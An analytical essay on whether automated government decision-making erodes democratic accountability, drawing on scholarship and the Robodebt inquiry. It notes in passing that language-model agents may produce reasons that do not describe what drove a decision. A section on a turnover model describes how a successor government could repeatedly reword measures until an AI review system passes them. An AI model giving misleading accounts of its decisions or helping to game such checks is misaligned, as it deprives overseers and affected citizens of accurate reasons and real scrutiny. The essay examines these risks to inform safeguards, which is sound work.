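# Can automated government weaken democratic accountability without force?

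## What accountability, automation and coercion mean here

Automated government is the use of software to make public decisions about people, or to determine those decisions in practice when an official formally makes them. Tax authorities use it to assess returns, welfare agencies to grant or refuse benefits, and police forces to issue traffic fines. Some of this software is decades old and does little more than arithmetic on the contents of a form, while some ranks people by a statistical estimate of how likely they are to commit fraud.

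*Technology and Public Law* (Ng 2025), the opening chapter of a comparison of the United States, Britain and Australia, lists speed, lower cost and consistency as reasons governments buy automated systems. The case for consistency is serious. Some American adjudicators granted 3 per cent of the applications before them while others granted 88 per cent, a spread that immigration researchers call "refugee roulette". Human decisions can also be slow. The average wait in American social security cases passed 605 days in 2017, and 10,000 claimants died that year before their hearing. The fair comparison for automated government is with human administration as it actually was, which was not always careful or answerable.

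Automation could make government decisions harder to question even if every court stays open, elections take place on time and newspapers print what they like. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without clear definitions of accountability, automation and coercion, which are all used loosely.

### Accountability, tried on one refused benefit

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes any, because otherwise an official is only volunteering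 information. The definition is deliberately narrow. A ministry that publishes its source code is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody with standing can question it about the code. Consulting the public before acting is participation rather than accountability, because accountability concerns what an official has already done.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) opens with a case on which we can test these definitions, taken from Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*. After an elderly carpenter has a heart attack, his doctor does not allow him to return to work, but a work capability assessment finds him fit. Most of the forms are online, and he cannot use a computer. His case managers, tied to pre-programmed decision systems, will not and cannot take his circumstances into account.

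Suppose a man in this position loses his benefit and wants somebody to answer for it. The agency owes him an account of what evidence it held, which rule it applied and why the doctor's opinion did not prevail. A notice that he is "not eligible" gives him the result without explaining it. Somebody with authority, such as a tribunal judge, must also be able to ask questions and get answers from a person who knows. If the official at the hearing can only read out what the system produced, the judge's questions remain unanswered. Accountability also requires consequences. The tribunal can restore the man's payment, but if the same rule refuses the next thousand carpenters, the ruling has corrected one case without changing the agency's conduct.

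Other forums would handle the refusal quite differently from a tribunal. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain of delegation in which voters give power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. Parliament questions the minister about officials the minister may never have met, and voters judge their representatives at the next election, when one benefit refusal will matter very little. Courts are outside this chain. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed legal standards, but they depend on somebody bringing a case. Ombudsmen, independent officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, often cannot punish anyone. Bovens still counts them because they can be very effective in securing redress and because parliament can act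 on their findings. He writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" partly to include them. The press has no formal powers, but having to explain oneself on television is also a kind of consequence.

All of these forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a policy, and so many of them have moved on by the time it fails, that outsiders struggle to establish who did what. Software adds more contributors, such as the analyst who wrote the specification, the supplier, and the agency that sent the data.

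Most refusals reach a forum only if the person refused challenges them. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that American constitutional law often requires it as part of due process. They add that challenges can expose systemic errors, so an agency that makes appeals difficult also loses a way to find its own mistakes. Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues say on the page for their workshop on contestability that it needs meaningful explanations but is more than explanation or transparency. The carpenter, for example, might receive a clear statement of reasons and still be unable to use a right of appeal that he can exercise only through an online form. Scholars call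 the time, learning and stress involved in claiming or contesting something *administrative burden*, and it can make a legal right unusable in practice.

### The forms of automation

The simplest form of automation is the rule-based system, which applies rules that people have written and does not learn from data. When a Dutch child turns six or twelve, such a system automatically adjusts the family's child benefit. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

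In machine learning, by contrast, developers give a program records of past cases, and the program infers patterns that it applies to new ones. Governments usually use it to produce risk scores, which are numbers that rank people for checks or treatment. Ng gives the example of an American tool that picks out child welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death. Even when a score doesn't decide a case, it matters because it determines whose file an official opens. Written rules can also select cases in this way. The Dutch tax authority's computers decided about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year when van Eck studied them in 2015 and 2016, and fraud-risk rules chose the rest for officials to examine. An official may therefore have wide discretion (room to judge a case on its own facts) but no control over which cases arrive.

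Language-model agents are the newest form of automation. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. It becomes an agent when its operators let it search records, fill in forms or run other programs, step by step, towards a goal. An agent could read a claimant's letters, look up the file and draft a decision with reasons. This is a problem for accountability because the reasons are also generated text, and they may read well without describing what produced the decision.

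Ng considers machine learning more troubling for the rule of law than written rules, because its workings are opaque and past bias can enter through the data. Those concerns are fair, but written rules can also be opaque. Zouridis and colleagues report that in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because staff had been patching and extending the software for years. Simple rules can also do harm. Michigan's unemployment agency had its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct, and by Ng's account the state falsely accused more than 40,000 residents between 2013 and 2015.

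### From officials who judge to designers who write

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens get. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how such officials lost their role in two Dutch agencies.

At one of the agencies, which awarded student grants, officials used to judge each applicant, often someone they knew personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters, but automating one step meant standardising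 the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law spelled out the assessment in detail in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

Traffic fines followed the same path much faster. Until 1990, a speeding driver in the Netherlands met a police officer who might let him off with a warning, then perhaps a prosecutor, then perhaps a judge, and each of them could weigh the circumstances. That year, the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out the fine, so no official considered the case until the driver appealed. Drivers could still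 appeal, but on narrower grounds. A prosecutor could previously reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion there moves to designers, legal staff and IT specialists, who choose the definitions, give vague terms a precise meaning and link databases. Each of their choices applies to everybody at once. For example, the designers of the student grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the law. The case supports both sides of the argument, because the designers' interpretation applied until somebody sued, but the court then corrected it.

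Bovens and Zouridis think the change nearly perfected the application of the law, and they see no reason to miss the official who looked out of the window for cars. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where support was incomplete and civil servants relied on the system too heavily. This was an early example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other information shows it to be wrong. Bovens and Zouridis worry about rigidity, and that politicians approved the budgets and amendments one at a time without ever openly debating whether they wanted the result.

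Two agencies in one small country are a thin basis for a general thesis. The thesis was proposed only for large "decision factories" that process cases in bulk under detailed rules, not for schools, social work or courts. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject and noted studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion, partly through how they entered information into the system. They also stressed that formal authority had not moved, since a minister or senior manager must still approve a new link between databases. Officials therefore remain formally accountable to voters, but they judged political control of IT specialists to be "quite limited", and said that nobody had systematically studied whether democratic checks on developers had grown stronger.

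Dutch agencies pass data down a chain, so the computer's finding on a citizen's income becomes an input to decisions elsewhere. In the systems that van Eck examined, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. This can limit contestability, because a citizen might win an objection while the error continues to pass between agencies.

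### Coercing a person and coercing a court

Kiener's *Coercion*, in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. Force acts on the body, as when guards lock someone in a cell. A threat leaves the person to act, but makes the penalty for refusing severe enough that they comply. The historical survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes the state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest and most important uses of coercion.

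Philosophers disagree about what counts as coercion. John Stuart Mill included the pressure of public opinion. Caloia, whom Kiener cites, argues that even a nudge can become coercive. For example, researchers put mirrors in shopping carts to make people conscious of their weight, and the shame might put heavy pressure on obese shoppers. Some theorists reserve the word for illegitimate threats, so a justified fine would not qualify. A narrow, morally neutral sense works best for examining the relation between automation and democracy. If every nudge were coercion, nobody could ask whether nudges might replace coercion. The sense should be morally neutral because a fine is a threat backed by force, whether or not the person fined deserves it.

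On this definition, automated government routinely coerces people. Michigan seized the tax refunds of people it accused and took money from their wages. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to calculate debts against welfare recipients and the state's legal powers to collect them. So the claim that a government can weaken accountability without force would fail if "without force" meant without force against anybody.

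"Without overt coercion" here means that a state doesn't coerce the institutions that hold it to account, as it would by jailing critics, closing courts, banning parties or threatening voters and editors. The state may still use a great deal of force against individuals who owe money or are thought to owe it, such as by collecting debts or imposing fines.

Coercion of an individual can be hard to separate from coercion of an institution. If a tax office audits a journalist because of what she wrote, it puts pressure on both her and the press. How to classify the audit depends on whether the state is pursuing her as a taxpayer or as a critic. A harder case is a claimant who is frightened by a debt notice into not appealing. No official has interfered with the court, but it will never hear the case. This counts as coercion of an individual, and it is also one way accountability might shrink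 while every institution stays open.

### Three claims to test

The question in the title contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

One claim is that automation weakens contestability. Testing this means finding out whether people can obtain reasons for a decision, reach an official with the power to override the system, and get a wrong decision changed in time to help them. The answers have to be compared with contestability before automation, which was often poor. Zouridis and colleagues write that until the end of the 1980s, the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs and external accountability was largely absent.

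Another claim is that automation weakens oversight of government as a whole, meaning the ability of parliaments, auditors, courts and voters to question a policy and make somebody answer for it. This claim and the one about individuals can each be true without the other. Every claimant who appeals might win while nobody with power examines the rule that keeps producing the errors. Conversely, a system that gives individuals no hearing may keep records that let an auditor check a million decisions, which no auditor could do with the private judgements of a thousand clerks.

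The most ambitious claim is that environmental shaping can achieve what states have achieved by force. Environmental shaping means steering conduct by arranging options, defaults, obstacles or information, without commands or threats. The pre-filled Dutch tax return, which citizens need only check and sign, is a mild example. The claim needs cases in which a government obtained compliance, or silence, with less coercion than it would otherwise have used. Evidence that defaults change behaviour would not be enough, since a taxpayer who signs the pre-filled form knows that the tax office can also fine him.

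## The argument that efficient automation weakens oversight

The argument that automation weakens oversight does not depend on bad software. In its most interesting version the danger grows as the software improves, because a system that clears cases quickly and quietly gives courts and parliaments less reason to look at it. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists have worked on different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

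1. Turning a policy into software involves choices about what the policy means, and programmers make those choices without the public procedure that new rules normally go through.
2. Once the software is running, neither the person affected nor the official in charge can easily state the reasons for a decision.
3. So many designers, suppliers and officials contribute to the system that a court or parliament struggles to find the right person to question.
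4. Parliament seldom examines the system before an agency uses it.
5. Oversight therefore depends on complaints, and automation reduces the number that reach anybody with power.
6. So overseers discover fewer failures and governments answer for fewer of them, although nobody has threatened a court or a legislature.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about complaints. Courts and parliaments have never known much about day-to-day administration, and they have mostly coped because people complained when officials treated them badly. If those people still complain as often as before, and somebody still listens, the earlier premises describe an untidy system that overseers can fix.

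### Policy written as code

In American administrative law, an agency that wants to make a general rule usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments, while an agency that decides an individual case has to notify the person and hear them. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems merge these two activities. A programmer who decides how a benefits system treats, say, a month with three paydays is making a rule for everybody, but the public never gets to comment on it, and a claimant encounters it only through the result in her own case. Citron doubted that a hearing would help the claimant much, because notices explained little and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Experiments on human reviewers can test for that tendency.

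In automated systems from the early 2000s, programmers working for private contractors distorted policy when they translated it into code, because they had no training in the law. Some systems kept no record from which anyone could reconstruct a decision. Citron and Calo (2021) wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* that the same faults persisted more than a decade later.

The premise is plausible, but it implies that government was more accountable before automation than it was. The Dutch clerk who gave girls smaller grants because they could sew was also making policy that no public procedure had approved. His rule affected fewer people than a programmer's does, but a programmer's rule is written down, and people who can get access to it can challenge it, as the court case over Dutch student travel costs showed. The lack of a public procedure therefore matters most where outsiders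 cannot find out what the rule is.

### Reasons, suppliers and Parliament

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data on which officials base decisions. He worries that such a system could lack legitimacy even if its decisions were accurate. Suppose a program decided disability claims better than any official. Danaher would still see a problem if the people bound by its decisions could not follow or assess the reasons for them, much as one might object to rule by experts who are usually right but never explain themselves.

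How far this happens depends on the software. A rule-based system could print the relevant rule beside each refusal, if its owners had kept the rules easy to find. A statistical fraud score is harder to explain. An official can report that the score was 83, and perhaps which facts raised it, but there may be no reason of the kind a tribunal expects, such as "you worked too many hours in March". Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code*, a study of British government, add that code lacks the documented history of a statute. Anyone can read the announcements and debates that explain why Parliament chose a rule, but programmers often leave no record of their choices.

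The British government has used at least 55 automated systems, and the public does not know who developed at least 29 of them. One of these tools picks out immigration cases for officers to pursue, using nationality, age and another legally protected characteristic that the government redacted in the documents it released. The count comes from a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, so it reflects only what outsiders could find out, and the agencies presumably know whom they paid. A judge can also overturn a decision without knowing who built the system, because the agency remains legally responsible. Not knowing the developer is a bigger obstacle for someone trying to learn why a system went wrong or whether it is about to.

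Parliament has few opportunities to question the government's use of automation. Draft code does not go before it as draft laws do, even when the code determines who gets what. Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise departments, can examine a system once it is running, though Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think they have little power to stop or alter it. They also acknowledge that Parliament often scrutinises ordinary legislation poorly, because governments with a majority dominate its crowded timetable. Automation has still removed an opportunity for scrutiny, since ministers must face some debate when they bring a bill but not when they buy software. Judges can partly make up for this, and they have examined police facial recognition and the Post Office's accounting software in some detail, but only because somebody sued.

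### Complaints as a fire alarm

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, which takes a lot of time. In "fire alarm" oversight, they step in when citizens or interest groups report a problem. A sensible legislator with limited time will rely heavily on fire alarms, which work only if the people who notice a problem are able to report it.

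Appeals may correct few of an agency's errors. In a hypothetical example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10 per cent wrong. If 2 per cent of the people affected by those 10,000 errors appeal, and 60 per cent of the 200 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 120 errors and 9,880 stand. It can also truthfully report that appeals overturned only 0.12 per cent of its decisions, which a busy committee might find reassuring. Better tribunals would change little, because 9,800 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. Raising the share who appeal to 20 per cent would correct 1,200 errors at the same 60 per cent success rate.

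Clerks who got one case in ten wrong would leave the same 9,880 errors standing if claimants were just as reluctant to appeal. But a program's errors can be far easier to correct than 10,000 separate mistakes by clerks, which somebody would have to find one by one. This is a serious point in favour of automation. If a program made the same mistake 10,000 times, for instance by counting a loan as income, a single ruling against that rule could correct them all, provided that the agency has to apply the ruling to everyone and goes back through its files.

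The chance of a general ruling still depends on the number of complaints, because an appeal can succeed without addressing the rule itself, for example when the agency pays before the hearing. Suppose each successful appeal independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a general ruling. With 120 successes, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent of the people affected contest their decisions, there are 12 successes and the chance falls to about 11 per cent. That drop in complaints leaves 108 more people without a correction if the mistakes are separate, but if all 10,000 cases share one mistake, it makes correcting them all unlikely.

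Citron identified a related problem in American law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its benefits against its cost. She argued that this test works badly for software, because examining a system's logic has a high fixed cost and the benefit is spread over many cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert examination costs $500,000 and each error costs a claimant $1,000. The examination would cost far more than it saved in one claimant's case, but preventing the error in 10,000 cases would save claimants $10 million.

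Automation could reduce complaints or increase them, and we can't determine which from theory alone. People may not complain if they don't know that a decision was made, if the notice gives no reasons they could dispute, or if they assume that computers don't make arithmetic mistakes. But online forms can make complaining easier, and a thousand people who receive the same mistaken letter can find one another more easily than if different clerks had wronged each of them.

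### Fewer recorded failures

If efficient administration hides warning signs, countries with more digital governments should have fewer publicly recorded failures, whether or not they actually fail less often. Niu (2026) tried to test this in *The Chancellor Trap*. The title refers to imperial China, where the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, then could not keep up with the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve it with a stroke of red ink, but rejecting it meant doing the work again, so in practice the drafters governed. Niu argues that software that selects documents and drafts decisions can end up in the same position, and that errors handled within the system may never become public.

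The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contained any entry. The main predictor was the previous year's score on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend. A 0.1-point rise on the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident.

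The evidence for this is weak. With 80 observations, the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second method gave a result significant at 5 per cent, but it had to drop the four countries whose outcome never varied, leaving 48 observations. Where at least one incident was on record, there was no clear relation with the number of incidents per head. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the annual figures contain less information than their number suggests. A more basic problem is that the database includes failures of private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, which have little to do with how a welfare office handles complaints.

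Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish a safer country from one where harm draws less attention, and calls the study a plausibility probe. The paper also points to Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which highly digital governments did harm for years before it became widely visible. These cases show that harm can continue with little public notice, but since both were eventually exposed, they cannot be used to estimate how often such harm stays hidden.

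### The case for automation

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human officials are hard to oversee too. An official who refuses a claim writes down reasons, but he may have thought of them afterwards, and nobody can inspect his mind to check. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), call unwanted variation between people who judge the same sort of case "noise", and the variation between American asylum judges known as "refugee roulette" may be an extreme example. A program's owners can test it on ten thousand old cases before anyone relies on it. They can also log each decision, run a disputed one again, and correct a fault for everybody on the same day.

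The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese has built a legal defence of automation on similar grounds, partly in work with David Lehr. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) presents responsible automation as fulfilling administrative law's long-standing aim of stopping officials from putting their own goals before the legislature's. A programme that depends on thousands of officials gives them many chances to shirk or to favour somebody, while software has no private interests. Machine learning also needs a goal stated in mathematical terms, which Coglianese thinks could push legislators to say more precisely what they want.

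Coglianese answers the worry about reasons with an analogy. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but she doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe the type of algorithm and its objective, then show that it meets the objective at least as well as the existing process. American courts have often deferred to agencies on such technical questions. Accuracy can also matter a great deal. The American veterans' health service, for example, adopted a system because it identified patients at risk of suicide better than experienced psychiatrists did. Coglianese does fear a loss of empathy, and he wants people to keep the chance to speak to a human official and have their predicament acknowledged.

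This case defeats any version of the argument that assumes human officials were transparent. The thermometer analogy is less convincing, because a food company that doubts the reading can bring its own thermometer, while a claimant has no second fraud score to check the first against. Evidence that a system is right in 95 per cent of cases also does not show whether it is right in hers. Coglianese cites judicial deference to show that automated decisions can survive review, while Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards fear that British judges will defer in the same way and leave the software unexamined. Both may be right if deference makes automation lawful without requiring anyone to examine it.

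Many of the other advantages exist only if someone provides for them. Logs help when a system keeps them and an outsider can read them, but Citron and Calo describe systems that keep none. A mathematical goal clarifies policy for the public if it appears in a statute, but it may appear only in a supplier's specification. Consistency also carries a risk, because removing the variation between officials' decisions exposes everyone to the same mistake. Coglianese writes that his argument about corruption holds as long as the designers are accountable to the public and the objectives serve no private interest. Those conditions might no longer hold after an election.

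### What a later government inherits

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, formally models this possibility. Peterson accepts that records and standard procedures help overseers catch abuse, then considers what happens when a government that wants to evade oversight takes over. The model's two main players are a good-faith designer of the current administration, such as a legislature or an agency, and the next executive, which is autocratic with some probability and democratic otherwise.

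Events unfold in three stages. First, slow-moving safeguards, such as access controls and complaint bodies, are already in place. Next, the designers choose how much official work to route through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise it. They weigh cheaper administration against the risk of a bad successor, but their choice is limited because staff could not examine all the doubtful cases in a large system without standard criteria. Finally, the successor inherits the system they built.

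The review passes some proposed actions and flags others for delay or revision. Peterson calls the boundary between them the *alignment surface*, which here doesn't refer to an AI's values. Some actions are clearly lawful or unlawful, but many fall in a grey area where lawyers could disagree. A successor who wants to weaken democratic constraints can break the rules openly, or can submit a measure in the grey area, see whether it passes, and reword it and try again if it doesn't. Peterson calls this second route "within-form" erosion because every step has the proper paperwork.

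A president who wants to use a traditional regulatory agency against his opponents needs many officials to interpret the rules selectively and write justifications that agree with one another. Some will refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model handles the review instead, his staff can revise their submissions until the model approves them, and the model can also help them write plausible justifications for as many cases as they like. Theories of gradual disempowerment extend this argument from officials to everyone whose cooperation a state has needed.

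The successor needs to find only one gap, just as a claimant in the appeals needs only one good ruling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of both passing review and lasting long enough to do damage. The chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent with ten attempts at one office, and about 87 per cent with ten attempts at each of twenty offices. When the offices use standard criteria, he also learns more from each rejection, because what he learns at one office holds at the next.

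Peterson compresses this into a simple formula. If *F₀* is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the chance that at least one of the two routes succeeds is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F₀*) × e^(−*μ*), with *μ* = *μ₀* + *ηxs*.

Here *x* is the scale of the automated review and *s* is its degree of standardisation, or "codification", from 0 to 1. *μ₀* covers quiet abuse that would be possible anyway, and *η* is smaller when safeguards are stronger. Codification reduces *F₀* because departures from procedure become easier to spot, but it increases *μ*. The table shows how the two effects can combine, using invented values for *F₀* and setting *μ₀* to 0 and *ηx* to 0.4.

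| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet route succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 18% | 35% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 43% |

The paper's most striking result is that the first round of codification makes the country safer but the second makes it more vulnerable. This reversal occurs only if codification brings diminishing returns against open abuse and does not shrink the grey area too quickly. Peterson acknowledges that the reversal can disappear if clearer rules remove enough of the ambiguity. The paper has no data, so it shows that the danger is coherent but not how large it is. Older standardised procedures could carry the same risk, though Peterson thinks generative AI makes it worse because one kind of system can spread across many tasks.

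In the model, the damage might also outlast the reason for automating. A budget crisis can push a government to expand the system faster than its safeguards. When the crisis ends, a democratic successor may decide that rebuilding everything isn't worthwhile, so it repairs part of the system and keeps the rest. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, actions that are contested but still pass the required procedures will be more common where automated review is broad and standardised, especially where insiders get quick feedback from it. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

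Peterson separates codification into its parts and finds that better records for auditors always reduce the risk, while standard criteria that insiders can learn always increase it. The argument therefore doesn't support keeping fewer records. Reforms usually introduce both together, so the practical task is to separate them. An agency could give auditors the full log while limiting how many drafts a minister's office can submit, and keep the people who evaluate measures separate from those who carry them out. It would also need a complaints body quick enough to reverse a bad measure before it has had its intended effect.

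## What official inquiries found in Australia and the Netherlands

Official inquiries can order officials to hand over emails and testify under oath, so they can trace a warning through an agency and find out who dismissed it. Australia and the Netherlands have both held such inquiries into schemes that demanded large repayments from people who often owed little or nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients using an unlawful calculation. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents and wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. Both schemes ran for years without either government closing a court or banning a newspaper.

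### How Robodebt created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings as they went along, while the tax office held yearly totals from employers. Under Robodebt, the government compared the two and wrote to people whose totals did not match. If someone did not explain the difference, the government divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as that person's income in each one.

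Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no income. Spreading the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefit. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced it to zero (both figures are invented for simplicity), she would receive a demand for A$6,500 that she did not owe.

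Averaging is reliable only when a person's income barely changes, which is seldom true of people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the later inquiry, had warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

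The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it. That could mean finding old payslips from a former employer, although the department had legal powers to obtain wage records itself. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of the people contacted did not respond, far more than the budget allowed for. People might not respond because they were ill or because the letter had gone to an old address, but the scheme could still raise a debt against them.

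The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement with recipients, provides the most reliable totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It admitted in the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaged tax data. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but it later accepted an estimate that the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

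Staff began applying averaging on a large scale in July 2015, a year before the online system went live, so the software was not solely to blame. In February 2017, after heavy criticism, the minister had an official carry out a manual step before any averaged debt was calculated. Averaging continued, and over the next three financial years it was used in between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts raised. The manual step did little good because the official had to apply the same unlawful rule. Automation mainly increased the volume of debts, since the department had some 860,000 mismatches on file and could never have investigated them all by hand.

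### Legal advice that went nowhere

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that officials had known about the legal problem as early as 2014. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that in that year lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare law, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. It also reports that Human Services, the department that paid the benefits and wanted the scheme, found in the same year that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount its staff had worked out by hand.

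Social Services repeated its objection in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the draft brief, along with the reference to needing new legislation. The version that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February still stated that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March left out averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Ministers therefore approved a scheme that the proposal did not describe. The commission concluded that Morrison had failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

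Officials kept further legal advice from having any effect. In early 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for a legal opinion, but the commission found that his superior had staff drop the request because she feared the Ombudsman might see the result. Social Services then produced new advice that allowed averaging as a "last resort". The commission considered this advice wrong and believed its author had been pressured. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft opinion that again cast doubt on the scheme. Social Services paid for the draft but never asked for a final version, and more than a year later the government was still using averaging to raise debts.

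None of this required a computer. Human Services wanted averaging, and the code implemented it. Programmers had not quietly changed the policy while translating it into code, as Citron describes in American systems. The missing public procedure still mattered, because a bill to authorise averaging would have required the government to explain the method in Parliament, and software allowed the department to begin without a bill.

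### Recipients who won and changed nothing

Robodebt drew so many complaints that they strained the department's system for handling them, which is evidence against the claim that automation reduces complaints. Welfare groups wrote to ministers, recipients organised online, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of her department about the errors. By January 2017 the criticism was, in the commission's word, "deafening". The complaints served as what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, alerting the government to the problem, but the government publicly denied that there was one.

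Some recipients also took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review and replace decisions. Its members set aside a number of averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017, one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and ordered Human Services to recalculate using actual fortnightly pay. The department's lawyers found no error in his decision, and the department did not appeal. It complied in that case but continued to use averaging for everyone else.

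The lack of an appeal mattered because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases and any findings about Robodebt public. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal it had already begun, after a government lawyer noted that the case would bring the scheme's legality into the open. Human Services also did not tell other tribunal members about the cases it had lost. A recipient who appealed later had to make the whole argument again, probably without knowing that anyone had made it before.

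Carney ruled less than a year after the online system went live. The ruling could have corrected every averaged debt, but a first-tier decision bound the department only in the case being decided, so the mistake continued for another two and a half years. The Attorney-General's Department records the commission's view that Robodebt was a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

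The commission found that in 2017 the Human Services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage others from commenting. It called this an abuse of power. Tudge did not jail or formally threaten anyone, but a person who depends on a department for rent money has good reason to keep quiet after seeing it discuss someone else's file in a newspaper. This is the part of Robodebt that comes closest to coercing critics.

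### A misled ombudsman and a court the government avoided

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry on his own initiative and asked about the legal basis for averaging. Social Services at first sent only its new, favourable advice and held back the advice from 2014. When it later sent both, it falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 relied heavily on the department's assurance that Robodebt was lawful. Ministers and officials quoted the report to defend the scheme for the next two years, so the investigation probably helped to keep Robodebt going.

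He returned to the subject in 2019 and drafted a section on legality. The head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a court case. He removed the section. Two weeks later she received draft advice that the recipient in that case had good prospects of winning, and she did not correct what she had told him.

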